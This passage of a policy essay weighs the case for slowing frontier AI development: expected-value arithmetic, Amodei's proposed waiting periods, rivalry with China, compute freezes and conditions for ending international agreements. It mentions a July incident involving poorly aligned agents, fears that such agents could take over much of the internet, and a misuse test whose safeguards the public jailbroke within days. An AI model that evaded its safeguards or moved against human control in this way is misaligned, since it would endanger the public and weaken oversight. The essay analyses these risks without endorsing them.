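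The letter is weak evidence about how many experts want a slowdown now. Its signatories are a self-selected group, and no one knows how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign. The signatories also asked only for the ability to slow down, which is much easier to support than a slowdown itself.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let p be the probability that AI becomes so dangerous that slowing down would bring a benefit of 10, and assume that slowing down costs 4 if it doesn't. Slowing down immediately is worth

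10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4,

which is positive only if p is above about 29 percent. Now suppose that building the tools costs 0.5 and that governments use them only if the danger becomes clear. The value is then 10p − 0.5, which is positive above 5 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 15 percent should sign the letter but oppose slowing down today.

The tools are less valuable if the warning comes too late. If governments recognise the danger early enough in only half of cases, the value falls to 5p − 0.5, which is positive only if p exceeds 10 percent. People who expect little warning therefore have more reason to slow down before anyone can prove it is necessary.

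In his September essay, Amodei argued for a slower pace now. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as poorly aligned as those in the July incident, could take over much of the internet. He wanted more time for the technical work and for the public to deliberate about how to use AI. But he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting independent evaluators, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out. Coordinated limits would depend on other companies and probably on the US government, which would have to grant an exemption from antitrust law.

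In November Amodei made a more specific proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which gives people time to study a model before it speeds up further development. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version with an exception for safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that much research could plausibly serve both safety and further development.

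According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the July incident that labs may have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. This would mainly be work for people outside the labs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the research priorities agreed in Singapore, report that new AI models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Labs can help find the flaws faster, but the many organisations that use the software still have to install the fixes. More time would help them do this even if every lab already had excellent internal safeguards.

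The 2023 survey largely did not cover this benefit because its statements were about what labs should do. The benefit also depends less on fears about losing control of AI, since flaws in hospital or bank software are dangerous whether a criminal or an autonomous agent exploits them. But a delay helps only if organisations repair their systems during it and attackers don't gain the same capabilities from another developer.

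### Opposition from governments and industry

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, the danger of losing a technological contest outweighs the benefits of extra safety work. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. The objection is understandable, since Amodei calls for international cooperation but also demands continued limits on chip sales to China.

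Other critics distrust whoever would enforce the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei would give a regulator the power to stop development without explaining how to keep the regulator's interests aligned with the public's. He also expects large labs to write rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier AI, which limits this problem, but a company trying to become a frontier lab would still face it.

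Zvi criticises Amodei from the opposite direction. He supports independent audits and pre-release tests, but doubts they will have much effect unless someone can act on a bad result. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a pause mainly because rivals would continue, or because he thinks AI can be built safely without one.

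These people disagree about more than whether safety practices are valuable. Zvi and Amodei both want testing and outside evaluators, but they disagree about how much safety those can provide. Le Pogam objects to the power that a slowdown requires, so his argument would apply even if every practice worked perfectly.

### Rivals and the size of a lead

The most familiar argument against a lab slowing down on its own is that less careful developers will catch up. Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma: all of them would be better off if they all slowed down, but each does best by continuing, no matter what the others do. In that situation, a lab has reason to break even an honest promise to slow down, so only an enforced rule can hold the labs back.

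The labs may be in a slightly easier situation. A company that cares about its own safety might prefer to slow down as long as the others do too. It would then need reliable evidence that the others had slowed down, but not necessarily a penalty to keep it from cheating. Altman's agreement with Amodei about pacing is consistent with this, though it is easy to agree publicly without slowing down. Google's conduct is less encouraging, since it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

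Anthropic's policy has moved away from promising to stop alone. The company had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models in some circumstances, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 it adopted a third version of its safety policy. Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says this version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next training run without waiting for rivals to do the same. It has remained willing to slow down by choice, but outsiders now have a weaker commitment to hold it to.

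How much time a lead can provide is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the leaders are L months ahead, and call normal speed 1. They slow to speed v while their rivals continue at speed u, which is greater than v. The rivals catch up after L/(u − v) months. By then the leaders have delayed their own progress by

L(1 − v)/(u − v) months.

If the rivals keep their normal speed, u is 1 and the delay is exactly L. Whether the leaders stop completely or slow down only a little, they can delay progress by no more than their lead, because someone else then reaches the same point.

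Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes the American lead over China to be about seven months. American labs that slowed down without China could then gain at most seven months, which would use up their whole lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two. If American labs worked at half speed, Chinese development would have to slow by about a fifth to allow a 12-month delay, and by about a third to allow a 24-month delay. Restrictions on chip sales or an agreement with China might help slow it.

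The calculation assumes that rivals make progress independently. Some of them learn from the leaders' published research or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. Zvi also thinks the American lead is effectively larger than Amodei believes, especially when judged by how fast China would advance the frontier after reaching it.

The gaps between American labs are smaller. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may also have given up much of a several-month lead by withholding Mythos. A lab can give up its lead this way perhaps once or twice, so a longer slowdown would need other labs to take part.

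### A jump when the limits end

A slowdown could also lead to faster progress later. During a limit on training, companies may continue to buy chips and build data centres. When the limit ends, they could train a much larger model than any used before, and safety researchers would have no experience with models of intermediate size.

If the available computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a one-year freeze on the size of training runs leaves labs with four times as much as they are allowed to use. Lifting the freeze all at once would permit a fourfold jump in the size of training runs. If the limit instead doubled every three months, it would catch up with the available computing power after another year, and researchers could study several intermediate models during that time.

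Finke favours gradual increases of this kind. He also points out that a limit on computing power would not stop AI from improving, because labs could still find better training data and methods. These improvements would make the jump at the end of a freeze smaller, but they also mean that the freeze would delay AI progress less than it appears to.

If an agreement has a fixed expiry date and developers are confident that it will not be renewed, Finke expects them to use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid expansion. The agreement might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. OpenAI's August procedure avoided some of this problem on a small scale, because the company ran smaller experiments and checked its safeguards before restarting the large run.

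In the 2023 survey, many more respondents supported increasing computing power gradually than supported holding back models far ahead of existing ones. Someone with those preferences could consistently favour a permanently slower pace but oppose a year-long halt if they expected it to end in a sudden jump.

### The price of delayed benefits

A slowdown would also delay any benefits of AI. Amodei takes this drawback seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to many deaths even if it prevented a disaster.

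People who accept this can still disagree about slowing down if they expect different losses from a catastrophe. If a one-year slowdown gives up the benefits of one year of AI progress, and a catastrophe would destroy 100 years' worth, the slowdown is worthwhile when it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If society would instead recover after losing five years' worth, the slowdown has to reduce the probability by more than 20 points.

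These numbers are only illustrative, and the comparison treats every year as equally valuable. But it shows that two people can agree that a year of safety work would reduce the risk by, say, five percentage points and still reach opposite conclusions about a slowdown, because one expects a catastrophe to be permanent and the other thinks people would repair the damage. Surveying them about audits or interpretability would not reveal this disagreement.

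Delaying only one kind of capability could reduce the benefits lost in a slowdown. OpenAI planned to release Astra but restrict its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group, so most users would lose only some of the model's benefits. This works better for abilities that a lab can separate from the rest of a model than for a general increase in competence, where much the same improvements may be both useful and dangerous.

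### Agreement on when to stop slowing down

If governments agreed to slow down, they would also need to decide when to speed up again. Finke examined eight international agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none set specific conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. An AI agreement would need such conditions, or at least a process for setting them, since most proposed limits on AI development are meant to be temporary.

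Expert agreement looks like a natural condition, but Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the most promising methods for addressing each would currently produce contradictory answers and "no clear majority". He also thinks the survey might uncover unexpected common ground, and that opinions will converge as the risks become clearer.

His prediction is consistent with the Singapore meeting, where Bengio and colleagues found a high level of agreement on research priorities. Experts can agree that a problem deserves research without agreeing on which method will solve it. A slowdown that ends when the problem is solved depends on agreement about the method.

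The labs' short pauses were easier to end because their conditions could be checked. A team can check whether a cluster blocks outgoing traffic or whether a monitor covers every relevant run, and Anthropic set such conditions for its reassigned staff. A test for whether alignment research has made enough progress is much harder to write. A lab could count published papers or solved benchmark problems, but it would then have a reason to produce those instead of the understanding they are supposed to represent.

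Finke describes a test of whether a model resists misuse. Testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make the system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people found methods within five days that worked on all ten. A slowdown agreement that ended after the first round of testing would have ended too early.

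He compares several conditions for relaxing a limit by how accurately they track the danger and how easily everyone can verify them. A fixed date is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly. Progress in safety research would track it much better but is harder to verify. A country that wanted the limits to continue could keep demanding more evidence, and companies eager to resume could accept too little.

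Finke therefore proposes starting with a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the participating countries couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The notice period is meant to give members time to respond if an outsider began building a frontier data centre, and Finke bases it partly on the fastest construction of one, which took about four months.

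This plan allows countries to slow down before experts agree on what would make it safe to continue. It also delays benefits by several years with no certainty that the research will succeed, which is the drawback opponents are least willing to accept. Finke reports that, in a public conversation in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.
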